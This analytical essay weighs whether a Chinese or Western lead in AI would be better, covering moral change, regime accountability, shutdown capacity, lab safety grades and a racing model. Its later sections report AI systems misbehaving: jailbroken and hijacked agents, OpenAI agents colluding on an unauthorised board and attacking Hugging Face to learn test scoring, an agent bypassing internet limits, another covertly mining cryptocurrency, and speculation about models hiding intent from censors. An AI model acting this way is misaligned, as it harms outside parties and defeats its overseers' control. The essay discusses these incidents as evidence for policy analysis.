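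This argument assumes that the best futures are far better than merely pleasant ones. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for Forethought, defends that assumption. Forethought counts one future as twice as good as another if a gamble with a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction within a few hundred years is as good as getting the second for certain.

The essays describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond it as they choose. Many people would surely refuse to swap this for a 10% chance of the best possible future, so they must think it is worth more than a tenth as much as the best one.

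Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that a society can seem wonderful while getting something very important wrong. Slave owners could think they lived in a good society, and a future society might mistreat huge numbers of conscious machines without noticing. The essay also considers the possibility that the value of a future comes from multiplying its parts rather than adding them. A society that gets five things half right achieves 50% of the possible value if they add up equally, but only about 3% if they multiply (0.5⁵). The essay calls moral views "fussy" if they rate most pleasant futures far below the best and "easygoing" if they don't, and concludes that plausible easygoing views are surprisingly hard to construct.

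A narrow target may not be hard to hit if people aim at it. *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Which country leads in AI could therefore matter a great deal if it affected whether people tried to find out what was best and were free to act on it.

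Let the best future be worth 1 and a comfortable one v. Suppose that a Chinese lead would certainly produce the comfortable future. An open Western one would have a chance r of the best future and a chance d of a worthless one, and would otherwise be merely comfortable too. The advantage of the Western lead is then

r × (1 − v) − d × v.

With r at 20% and d at 5%, the advantage is about 0.2 if a comfortable future is worth 0.01, which is 20 times the value of that future. But if a comfortable future is worth 0.9, the advantage becomes −0.025, and the safer Chinese future is better. Elias Au-Yeung, another commenter on OscarD's essay, similarly suggested that an American-led future would have a wider range of outcomes, including more of the worst ones.

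If easygoing views are right, OscarD's argument therefore gives little reason to prefer a Western lead. The choice would depend more on avoiding disasters and on how people lived in the meantime. People who value freedom and democracy in themselves could still have reason to prefer the West, but OscarD deliberately left that value out of the argument. If fussy views are right, the argument still depends on openness giving people a real chance of finding something much better. Cutting r to 1% in the first example reduces the Western advantage from about 0.2 to less than 0.01.

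### Whether the West leads in moral change

OscarD called his claim about Western moral progress an "impression", and when a commenter, Kiara, asked for evidence, he admitted that part of it was "vibes-based". The historical record gives the claim some support.

The campaign against slavery is probably the best example. British ships had carried about two and a half million Africans across the Atlantic by the time campaigners began organising mass petitions in the late 1780s. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. China didn't abolish slavery in law until 1910, though earlier rulers had attacked it. Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves in AD 9, and the Yongzheng emperor ended the legal outcast status of several hereditary groups in the 1720s. Wang's ban lasted only about three years, and neither ruler's reform led to a movement that outlasted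 him.

Women's rights have a similar history. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, but Switzerland didn't until 1971. Soon after taking power, China's communists passed the 1950 marriage law, which banned forced marriage and concubinage and let women seek a divorce. OscarD himself notes that Soviet women joined the workforce earlier than most Western women. An authoritarian government can evidently bring about moral change when its leaders want it, but it is much less willing to let citizens demand it. In 2015 Chinese police detained five women for over a month for planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment.

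The West has also done terrible things while it had parliaments and newspapers. Belgium was a constitutional monarchy when its king, Leopold II, began running the Congo as his private property in 1885. His agents forced people to collect rubber, and millions may have died. The journalist E. D. Morel helped expose this, and in 1908 the Belgian parliament took the colony away from Leopold. Open institutions did correct the mistake, but only after 23 years, and the Congolese remained under Belgian rule until 1960. A country that leads in AI may be equally slow to correct harm to people who can't vote there.

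David Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, attribute 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. Their count excludes accidental famines and misses most of the slave trade, which happened before 1800, and they are unsure about many of their classifications, but a difference that large is probably real. Such figures can still miss killings that democracies helped others commit. A reader of the paper pointed to the killing of 500,000 to one million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence.

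More moral change also doesn't always mean progress. Europe produced liberalism and feminism, but also fascism. Joseph_Chu, another commenter, noted that the Marxism of China's ruling party came from the West too. The historical evidence that open societies produce many moral ideas is stronger than the evidence that they reliably choose the good ones.

Animals are a difficult case for both China and the West. The European Union has banned the smallest battery cages since 2012, while China has no general law against cruelty to animals. But Americans kill more than nine billion chickens a year, and the federal law on humane slaughter doesn't cover them. OscarD allows that concern for animals may simply develop after a country has been rich for a while. The commenter Kevin Xia thought China might give up factory farming sooner than the United States if meat substitutes became cheaper, because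 Americans treat them as a political issue. Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cell-grown meat in 2024, while China's agriculture ministry has included it in its research plans.

Chinese philosophy is also more varied than the party's version of it. In the fifth century BC, Mozi taught that people should care impartially about everyone, condemned wars of conquest, and judged policies by whether they benefited the people. Joseph_Chu compared his school, Mohism, to utilitarianism, which Western philosophers developed more than 2,000 years later. In 1948 the Chinese philosopher and diplomat Peng Chun Chang drew on Confucian ideas when he helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

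Mohism flourished while China was divided into competing states and faded after the Qin unified them in 221 BC. This suggests that Chinese culture could produce new moral ideas, but that these ideas did better when a thinker who displeased one ruler could move to another's court.

### What Taiwan can show

Taiwan is a more recent test of whether culture or institutions matter more. It shares much of China's language, religion and philosophy, but it has had free elections since the 1990s. OscarD says Taiwan does much better than the mainland on liberalism and moral innovation, though he gives no figures. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, gave Taiwan 94 in 2025, the United States 84 and China 9. In 2019 Taiwan became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage, two years after its constitutional court ruled that it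 had to.

The comparison is imperfect because Taiwan was a Japanese colony for 50 years, grew rich earlier than China, and has relied on American protection. Still, Taiwan is very strong evidence against the idea that Chinese culture can't support an open society.

Taiwan's history can also be a reason for optimism about the mainland. Until 1987 the Kuomintang, the nationalist party that had lost the civil war to the communists, kept Taiwan under martial law and imprisoned or executed thousands of its opponents. It then gave up its monopoly on power without a war. But it did so under pressure from domestic opposition and the United States, and much of the change came after President Chiang Ching-kuo died in 1988. A government that used AI to lock in its rule could be free of all these pressures.

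### The dispute over eternal punishment

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, wrote the most popular reply to OscarD. He pointed out that some of the moral ideas OscarD would most dislike are also more common in the West, such as the belief that certain acts and even thoughts deserve eternal punishment. An AI that did exactly what such believers wanted might be terrifying. He was torn between the two futures and said he might slightly prefer the Chinese one, despite his family's history with the party, but he thought both were incredibly risky if the transition happened soon.

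Almost four months later, Althaus replied with survey results from his study of fanaticism. The researchers had questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the 1,084 who passed their quality checks. One question was whether people should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two others were about building a system that would make people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever.

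Respondents counted as consistent supporters if they agreed with one of these statements, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Depending on the statement, about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans met this standard. If the figures are right, Dai's worry counts against a Chinese lead.

Dai then found a figure in the supplementary data implying that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain. Althaus explained that the figure came from a table that included people who had failed the quality checks. Among those who passed, a quarter of the Chinese respondents put the share at 10% or more. Dai replied that if so many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, those who remained might be less reliable too.

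Clare Harris, the co-author who analysed the survey, answered that people clicking at random would rarely count as consistent supporters. She is right, because someone answering at random has a 3/7 chance of agreeing with a statement and a 1/11 chance of choosing "forever", so at most about 4% would qualify. But careless people don't always click at random. Someone who agreed with every statement, picked the last option in each list and gave a small percentage for the pain question could still have qualified, even though the researchers removed anyone who said both that nearly everybody deserved extreme happiness and that nearly everybody deserved endless pain.

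The researchers also recruited the British and American respondents through one company and the others through another. Atheists and agnostics made up 39% of the American sample, compared with about 14% of an American sample from the second company, which is much closer to their share of the general population. If belief in hell makes people more likely to support creating one, the survey may have underestimated American support. The samples were also small. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly, each country would have about 180, and a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

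The survey is therefore weak evidence that Chinese people are more vengeful than Americans. It is somewhat better evidence that a worrying minority in both countries say they would support something monstrous. Perhaps few of them mean it, and mainstream Christian and Muslim theology leaves the creation of hell to God. In either country, the danger would be greatest if someone from that minority gained sole control of a superintelligence.

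### Whether a Western lead would stay open

OscarD's argument depends on the West staying open to new ideas after it has won. Dai doubts that it would. Dai expects copies of one AI, or systems that share its values, to eventually do most of the work in the economy, because they would waste less effort on conflicting aims. Today's variety of values would then disappear even if nobody seized power.

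Althaus also fears the opposite outcome, in which groups within the West use AI to set up self-sufficient communities or space colonies under their own rules. Some of these might be wonderful, but others might torture people or conscious machines where no outsider could stop them. A central authority could prevent this, but it would need a great deal of power over everyone else. He adds that when scarcity no longer matters, politics may be mostly about ultimate values, on which fanatics won't compromise.

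Democracies have tried to lock in bad rules. The American constitution banned any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress stop the import of slaves. Congress ended the trade as soon as that date arrived. If the founders had set no end date and had used AI systems to enforce the rule forever, later generations could not have corrected it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it might be good to build institutions that could change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would protect people's ability to change their minds without deciding in advance what they should conclude. It would still involve difficult choices, including whether foreigners and conscious machines could vote. A Western government is more likely than the CCP to choose such an arrangement, since it already accepts that voters may replace it. But if a few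 people gained control of the AI, they would make that choice. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the most important questions would then be how those people decided what to do and whether they would use AI to become wiser.

A Western government with a decisive strategic advantage would also no longer face pressure from foreign rivals, which has sometimes improved American policy. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was helping Soviet propaganda and damaging America's reputation abroad. Two years later, the court ruled that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. The justices had other reasons, but a country that dominated the world would have less reason to care what other countries thought of it.

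## Which leader is more likely to keep control of its AI

The futures compared so far all assume that people control the AI. If the leading country lost control of its AI, it would matter little whether Xi had meant to share the wealth or what protections the US Constitution offers. A country with worse rulers could therefore be the better leader if it were much more likely to keep control.

How much more likely depends on how much worse its rulers are. Let k be the chance that the leading country keeps control and v how well things go if it does, and count loss of control as 0. A lead is then worth k × v, and a Chinese lead is better when

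k(China) / k(US) > v(US) / v(China).

Suppose a future in which the United States controls its AI is worth 100, one in which China controls its AI is worth 80, and one in which either loses control is worth 0. If the United States has a 60% chance of keeping control, a Chinese lead is better only if China's chance is above 75%. If the Chinese future is worth only 40, China would need an impossible 150% chance. And if the Chinese future is worth 80 but the American chance is 95%, a Chinese lead is worse even if China is certain to keep control. So control outweighs the rulers' values only if losing it is a serious danger and one country is clearly better at preventing it.

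People who fear a Chinese victory don't always have AI takeover in mind. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a forum discussion about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), one participant attributed about 40% of the harm to a higher risk of AI takeover and 60% to a worse future under human control. Another had heard people stress takeover on one occasion and Chinese values on another, and suspected that they chose whichever argument would persuade the listener.

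### A party that tolerates no rivals

The best-known argument for China comes from Victor Shih, one of the political scientists who studied promotions in the Central Committee. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the party is very afraid of a foreign enemy or one of its own members using AI to usurp its power, so it wants to be able to stop everything if necessary. His main evidence is a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who would probably oversee any large Chinese AI project. Shih paraphrased Ding as saying that China should invest in AI but can't go all out without knowing what the brakes are.

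Shih expects the party to put people in government agencies and companies whose job is to stop an AI when something goes wrong. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut down its AI. He has not seen this at DeepSeek but infers it from the fact that every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

If Shih is right, people who fear a rogue superintelligence might find the party's obsession with power reassuring, because a government that won't tolerate a rival party, church or billionaire is unlikely to accept an AI that threatens its power. Some Chinese experts close to the state have described the danger in similar terms. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes Fang Binxing, who helped design China's internet censorship, as warning that AI systems that came to defend their own "right to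 survive" might fight human beings. Under a Chinese standard for generative AI, companies should also be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such worries are in either country.

The Chinese government has also been willing to hurt its own technology companies. Its crackdown in 2020 and 2021 wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value. In early 2026 it held up purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had cleared for sale and Chinese laboratories badly needed. This was probably meant to help Chinese chipmakers catch up, so it is weak evidence of caution about AI itself. China's rules protecting workers from replacement by AI may also slow adoption a little. But the government eased its crackdown on technology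 companies when the economy slowed, and it considers AI far more important to national power than online shopping.

Shih's example of what would make the party shut down an AI is less reassuring. He imagined an AI generating material about the banned Falun Gong movement faster than censors could remove it. But a model trying to escape human control would have every reason to avoid forbidden subjects, and might seem loyal to the party until it was too late. People trained to watch for subversive content could easily miss such a model. They would also need courage to shut down a national champion on a suspicion, since a false alarm could end their careers.

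Being able to shut down a model at its developer's headquarters is little use once other people have copies. Anyone with enough computers can run the open-weight models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in places where no Chinese official could switch them off. This matters little while the models are too weak to be dangerous on their own. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be starting to keep their best models private, which would make Shih's brakes more useful.

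Fear of AI also hasn't stopped the party from promoting it. Patel pointed out that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Beijing encouraged companies to adopt its model as fast as possible and Xi met its founder. Shih agreed that the party would invest heavily and help DeepSeek get chips. He thinks the party wants both the technology and a way to slow or stop it. Most American laboratories say they want the same.

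### Finding out that something is wrong

A government can only stop a dangerous project if someone tells it about the danger. Participants in the forum discussion feared that a Chinese project would hide warning signs and reckless decisions, and that its employees would be afraid to speak out.

The start of the Covid pandemic shows that the Chinese system can suppress warnings but can also act quickly. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan made Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, sign a statement that he had made false comments, after he had warned colleagues about a new pneumonia. On 23 January, the government locked down the city of 11 million people almost overnight. Shengjie Lai and colleagues (2020) estimated that if China had taken its measures three weeks earlier, it would have had about 95% fewer cases by the end of February. If an AI were improving fast, a three-week delay might be too long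 to keep control of it.

Better advice could compensate for some of this. Shih says that experts in China talk to the leadership all the time, and he thinks Xi is probably better prepared on AI than American leaders are. But he also says that some senior officials have risen despite bad decisions, perhaps because their poor records make them dependent on Xi and therefore loyal to him. He considers Ding Xuexiang one of the better people to have in charge.

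China also seems to have fewer people working on the problem. OscarD thinks far fewer people there than in the West deeply understand the risks of misaligned superintelligence, though he attributes part of this to the West's lead in AI research generally. But Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, found in its 2025 report on AI safety in China that the number of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI had more than doubled in a year. Concordia has a reason to present Chinese efforts favourably, and a count of papers doesn't show whether companies use the results.

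American companies have silenced people too. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California has since passed a law that protects employees of the largest AI developers when they report catastrophic risks. American whistleblowers can go to a newspaper, a court or a member of Congress, while Chinese whistleblowers have to report to superiors who may not want to listen.

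However, American freedoms could make a dangerous project harder to stop. The company could challenge a shutdown order in court, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon tried to punish it, and could spend heavily on lobbying. The person who began the forum discussion compared the two governments and said he wouldn't bet on the American one to "hit the big red button". He may be right that China could more easily stop a profitable project, but China is also less likely to learn of the danger in time.

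### Safety practice in the laboratories

The laboratories' current practices are more direct evidence, though much of it comes from interested parties. Anthropic, which competes with China's laboratories, says that in 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

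Anthropic also cites a government test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. It also found that AI agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated environment, some hijacked agents downloaded malware and stole passwords. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Testing Chinese models is part of CAISI's role in advancing American leadership.

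These gaps are too large for bias to explain, but newer Chinese models have done better. In July 2026 CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 malicious hacking requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, though tailored attacks worked more easily on it than on American models. But it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working cyberattack. Z.ai, its developer, published no safeguard results of its own.

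Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month later, also attempted cyberattacks despite its safeguards, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Britain's participation in the assessment makes these results harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

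CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers, so its tests leave out any filters that a Chinese company adds to its public service, while the American models have theirs switched on for the safeguard tests. This is a fair way to judge the risk of criminals downloading the model, but it exaggerates the difference for ordinary users. DeepSeek included its own safety tests in its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It rated the model about as safe as OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and safer with its filter added.

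Jailbreak tests measure protection against misuse, so a laboratory could pass them and still lose control of a more capable system. They are useful here mainly as a sign of how much effort a company puts into safety. Some work in China addresses loss of control more directly. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing extreme risks, and the laboratory tested models for self-replication and strategic deception.

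The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their overall safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D and Alibaba a D−, but the American companies Meta and xAI also got a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of superintelligence. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, so it has reason to grade harshly. The index also rewards public disclosure, which is less customary in China. Still, the grades suggest that it matters which American company is ahead.

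### Whether censorship teaches models to deceive

Censorship may also make it harder for Chinese developers to keep control of their AI, a problem American developers mostly avoid. A censored model has often learned the facts about the Tiananmen Square massacre from its training data, and its developers then train it to withhold or misstate them. Some people fear that this training teaches the model to deceive more generally, which would make it better at deceiving its makers if it ever developed goals of its own.

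Some evidence supports parts of this. Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara (2025) found that DeepSeek's model often mentioned politically sensitive facts in its step-by-step reasoning but left them out of its answer. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 model to write software and found serious flaws in 19% of the programs, which rose to 27% when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. Nobody had an obvious reason to train the model to do that, so it may have been an unintended effect of political training.

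Such side effects are plausible. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it became hostile in unrelated conversations, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. But their training was narrow and malicious, while a Chinese model gets a little political training mixed in with a lot of ordinary training to be helpful.

Direct comparisons don't show that Chinese models are more deceptive. In one test of open models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%, while two open models from OpenAI had rates of about 47% and 59%. In LieCraft, a game in which players have hidden roles, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was better at deceiving others than GPT-4o, and both were better at it than all the Chinese models tested. The LieCraft models are old, and more capable models may be better at every game. The test of open models measured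 how often models deceived rather than how well, so a model that rarely deceives could still be very good at it.

The censorship also seems fairly narrow. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Much of the censorship on Alibaba's service came from a separate filter, which wouldn't change the model itself. American companies also train models to avoid certain subjects, such as how to make drugs, though an open refusal is more honest than a false answer.

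A better test would train only one of two copies of a model to censor, then compare how well both deceived people about other matters. The hypothesis is possible but currently unsupported, so it deserves little weight in choosing between the two countries.

### The American incidents of 2026

American laboratories do better on most of these measures, but in 2026 they repeatedly failed to contain their own systems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the American AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was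 scored. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The two companies with the best grades in the safety index had both accidentally let AI systems attack outsiders.

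Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a longer delay to its largest planned run. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI stopped most training and use of its most capable models with tools (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). These pauses cost money and gave competitors time to catch up, so they are better evidence of caution than a promise would be. But they came after the incidents, and only months earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate.

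No Chinese laboratory has reported anything on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Chinese models were weaker, so they may have been less able to carry out such an attack, and an embarrassing failure would be easier to keep secret in China. But Chinese researchers do report some failures. In December 2025, a team linked to Alibaba wrote that an AI agent had, without being asked, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's security systems detected the activity before the researchers noticed it.

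### Why a close race makes everyone less careful

A laboratory's caution may depend less on its country than on which competitors are close behind it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

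A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team values that at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when the team is just as happy for the rival to win, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium).

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To win, the second team would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects s × (1 − e). It will stay behind as long as s − Δ is no more than s × (1 − e), so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is

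s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and causes a disaster 80% of the time. With a lead of 0.6, the risk falls to 40%. A lead of 1 means that the leader would still win if it took every precaution and its rival took none, so the leader can be completely safe.

Knowing more about one another's progress usually makes the teams less careful. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and capability matters quite a lot (μ = 2). If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own, the risk of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to win. If each also knows the other's, the risk is 42%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

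More teams usually raise the risk too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. With enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when μ = 5. In this version of the model, only weak teams take risks, and when capability matters enough, the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two.

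The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that teams know how dangerous their AI is, but real teams may underestimate the danger and be even less careful. It also treats safety only as a source of delay, although an AI that attacks outsiders can delay a company more than better safeguards would have. But its main mechanism is plausible and applies to American and Chinese teams alike.

### Narrow leads and wide ones

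OscarD uses similar reasoning to argue that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Because the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and both countries would then race recklessly. The United States is more likely to get a large lead, which it could use to work on safety at the crucial moment.

This argument rests on how China would come to lead, not on anything particular to the CCP, so a two-week American lead would be just as dangerous as a two-week Chinese one. If China pulled ahead by stealing American models, its lead would probably be tiny, but if the United States had stopped for several years while China continued, the lead might be wide enough to give Chinese laboratories time to be careful. OscarD also concedes that a leading China would probably have merged its AI projects under state control, which would reduce racing inside the country, but he thinks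 the effect would be weak.

Anthropic argues for a wide American lead because, if Chinese laboratories were close behind, companies would rush out models without proper checks and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It thinks tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects safety talks with China to go better if America is well ahead.

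Jeffrey Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead is safer. In ChinAI he cites Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams can sometimes lower the risk. But that finding is about the number of teams, not the size of a lead, and it applies when each team knows only its own strength. American and Chinese companies know a good deal about one another, because outsiders test their models within weeks of release. When the teams in Armstrong's model know the size of the lead, a wider lead makes the leader safer.

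Ding also argues, more persuasively, that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on safety, including any agreement that relied on devices built into chips to verify what each side was doing. If such controls widened the lead in the model from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. Whether real controls have such an effect is a matter of judgement, but Anthropic considers only the wider lead in its argument.

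The leader's nearest rival may also be in the same country. The leading American companies were often within weeks or months of one another in 2026, so an eight-month lead over China didn't give any of them eight months to spare. Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity, but the calculation can also be done for each rival separately. Suppose an American company leads China by 0.6 with enmity of 1, and another American company by 0.1 with enmity of 0.5. Competition with China alone would allow the leader a safety level of 0.6, but competition with the domestic rival allows only 0.2. In this case, holding back Chinese laboratories wouldn't raise the leader's safety level, while an agreement between the two American companies could triple it.

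The leader would also have to use its lead to slow down. Qian found that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough for that. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will sometimes give up a few weeks, but nobody has yet given up most of a lead. Avoiding an AI takeover may take less than people assume. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that spending about 5% more than is commercially sensible might give a 50% chance of avoiding one. A company could do that even in a fairly close race if its leaders wanted to, so their attitude to safety might matter more than an extra six months of lead. Most of the evidence suggests that the best American companies would be more likely to spend the 5%, though a 50% risk of takeover would still be terrible.

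Reducing enmity would help whoever leads. In the model, halving it does as much for the leader's safety as doubling the lead.

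## How analysts weigh a regime's intentions against structural risks

People who agree on most of the facts about China and the United States can still disagree about which should lead in AI. Some give most weight to what the rulers want, some to whether anyone can restrain them, and others to how the rivalry affects both countries.

### Four verdicts

Anthropic counts a Chinese lead among the greatest threats to a good transition to powerful AI. It worries that any powerful authoritarian government with frontier AI could automate repression at home and would help set the rules for AI elsewhere, and it says little about what Xi wants. The argument would still apply if Xi meant well, since nobody could hold him or his successors to those good intentions. Anthropic would have reason to change its position if it came to believe that voters and courts would be unable to restrain an American government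 with the same AI too, or that pursuing an American lead was more dangerous than a Chinese lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now sees more reason to slow down because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet in six to 12 months, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. But he wants to gain that time without giving up the American lead, so his view of China seems not to have changed.

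Hal Brands, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (2025) that whichever country leads in the most important technologies of its time usually writes the rules as well. He thought the United States was ahead but in a perilous position, partly because Trump was gutting policies that might hold China back. His claim about technology would apply to any two great powers. It is a reason to fear a Chinese lead only if China's rules would be worse, and someone who thinks they would be better could accept the claim and still favour China. And if Jeffrey Ding is right that power goes to the country that adopts a technology best, having the best models may not let any country set the rules.

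OscarD also prefers an American lead, mainly because of its long-run effects. He expects open societies to make more moral progress and American laboratories to work harder on alignment. He expects the average person to live fairly well under the Chinese Communist Party, and he thinks its persecution of minorities, though tragic, would count for little in a future with trillions of people. He found the effect on the risk of war too unclear to favor either side. He would have much less reason for his preference if a comfortable future were nearly as good as the best one, and he might prefer a Chinese lead if Chinese laboratories also became clearly better at keeping AI under control.

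Others think China probably won't win the AI race, but that a Chinese win wouldn't be much worse than an American one. They point out that the American government also uses AI for war, tried to punish a company that set limits on this, and governs a very rich country whose wealth is shared unevenly. They expect a few people to end up in charge wherever superintelligence appears, and they suspect the Chinese Communist Party would be quicker to shut down a rogue AI because it fears rivals. They would strongly prefer an American lead only if they believed that elections and courts could still restrain an American leader who had superintelligence.

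### A calculation with assumed numbers

A simple formula helps to locate these disagreements. Let r be the chance that people lose control of the AI, and a the chance that power ends up with rulers whom nobody can remove or restrain. Let u be how well things go under such rulers and d how well they go under accountable ones. If loss of control is worth 0, the value of a lead is

(1 − r) × [a × u + (1 − a) × d].

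Every number that follows is an assumption chosen to show how the formula behaves. Suppose r is 0.2 for both sides, and a is 0.4 for the West and 0.95 for China. Let accountable rule be worth 1 and unaccountable rule 0.4. Then

West: 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.61

China: 0.8 × (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.34.

China can't close this gap by being more careful, because a Chinese lead would be worth only 0.43 even if China were certain to keep control of its AI.

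If unaccountable rule is instead worth 0.8, because abundance makes nearly everyone rich and secure rulers mostly leave people alone, the West scores 0.74 and China 0.65. China would match the West if it reduced its risk of losing control to about 0.09, less than half the assumed Western risk. With the other numbers unchanged, a safety advantage can make China the better leader only if unaccountable rule is worth more than about 0.68. Arguing about which side is more careful may therefore not settle which would lead better until people agree on how bad life would be under rulers nobody could remove.

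When r is the same for both countries, the Western advantage is

(1 − r) × (a for China − a for the West) × (d − u).

Someone might think the choice of leader hardly matters for any of three reasons. Unaccountable rule might be nearly as good as accountable rule, American power might be almost as likely to escape control as Chinese power, or both countries might be likely to lose control of their AI. For example, if r is 0.9 for both countries, the advantage in the first case falls from 0.26 to 0.03. Anthropic's position implies a low u and a large difference in a. OscarD expects pleasant lives, but his u is also low because he compares them with the best future people could have.

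Rulers' intentions affect the result mostly through u, and they matter more in China because its rulers are more likely to be unaccountable. Raising u from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.30 to the value of a Chinese lead but only 0.13 to that of a Western one. Evidence about what the party wants therefore deserves attention even from people who think institutions matter most.

The formula uses the same u for both countries, which may be wrong. A person who seized power in America might be more ruthless than China's party leaders. If u is 0.2 for that person, a Western lead is worth 0.54, and a Chinese lead is worth the same if u is about 0.66 for China's rulers. The formula also leaves out war. If competition for the lead had a 10% chance of ending in a war that destroyed nearly everything of value, the value of either country's lead would fall by about a tenth. Competition may also change r and a.

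### The case against racing at all

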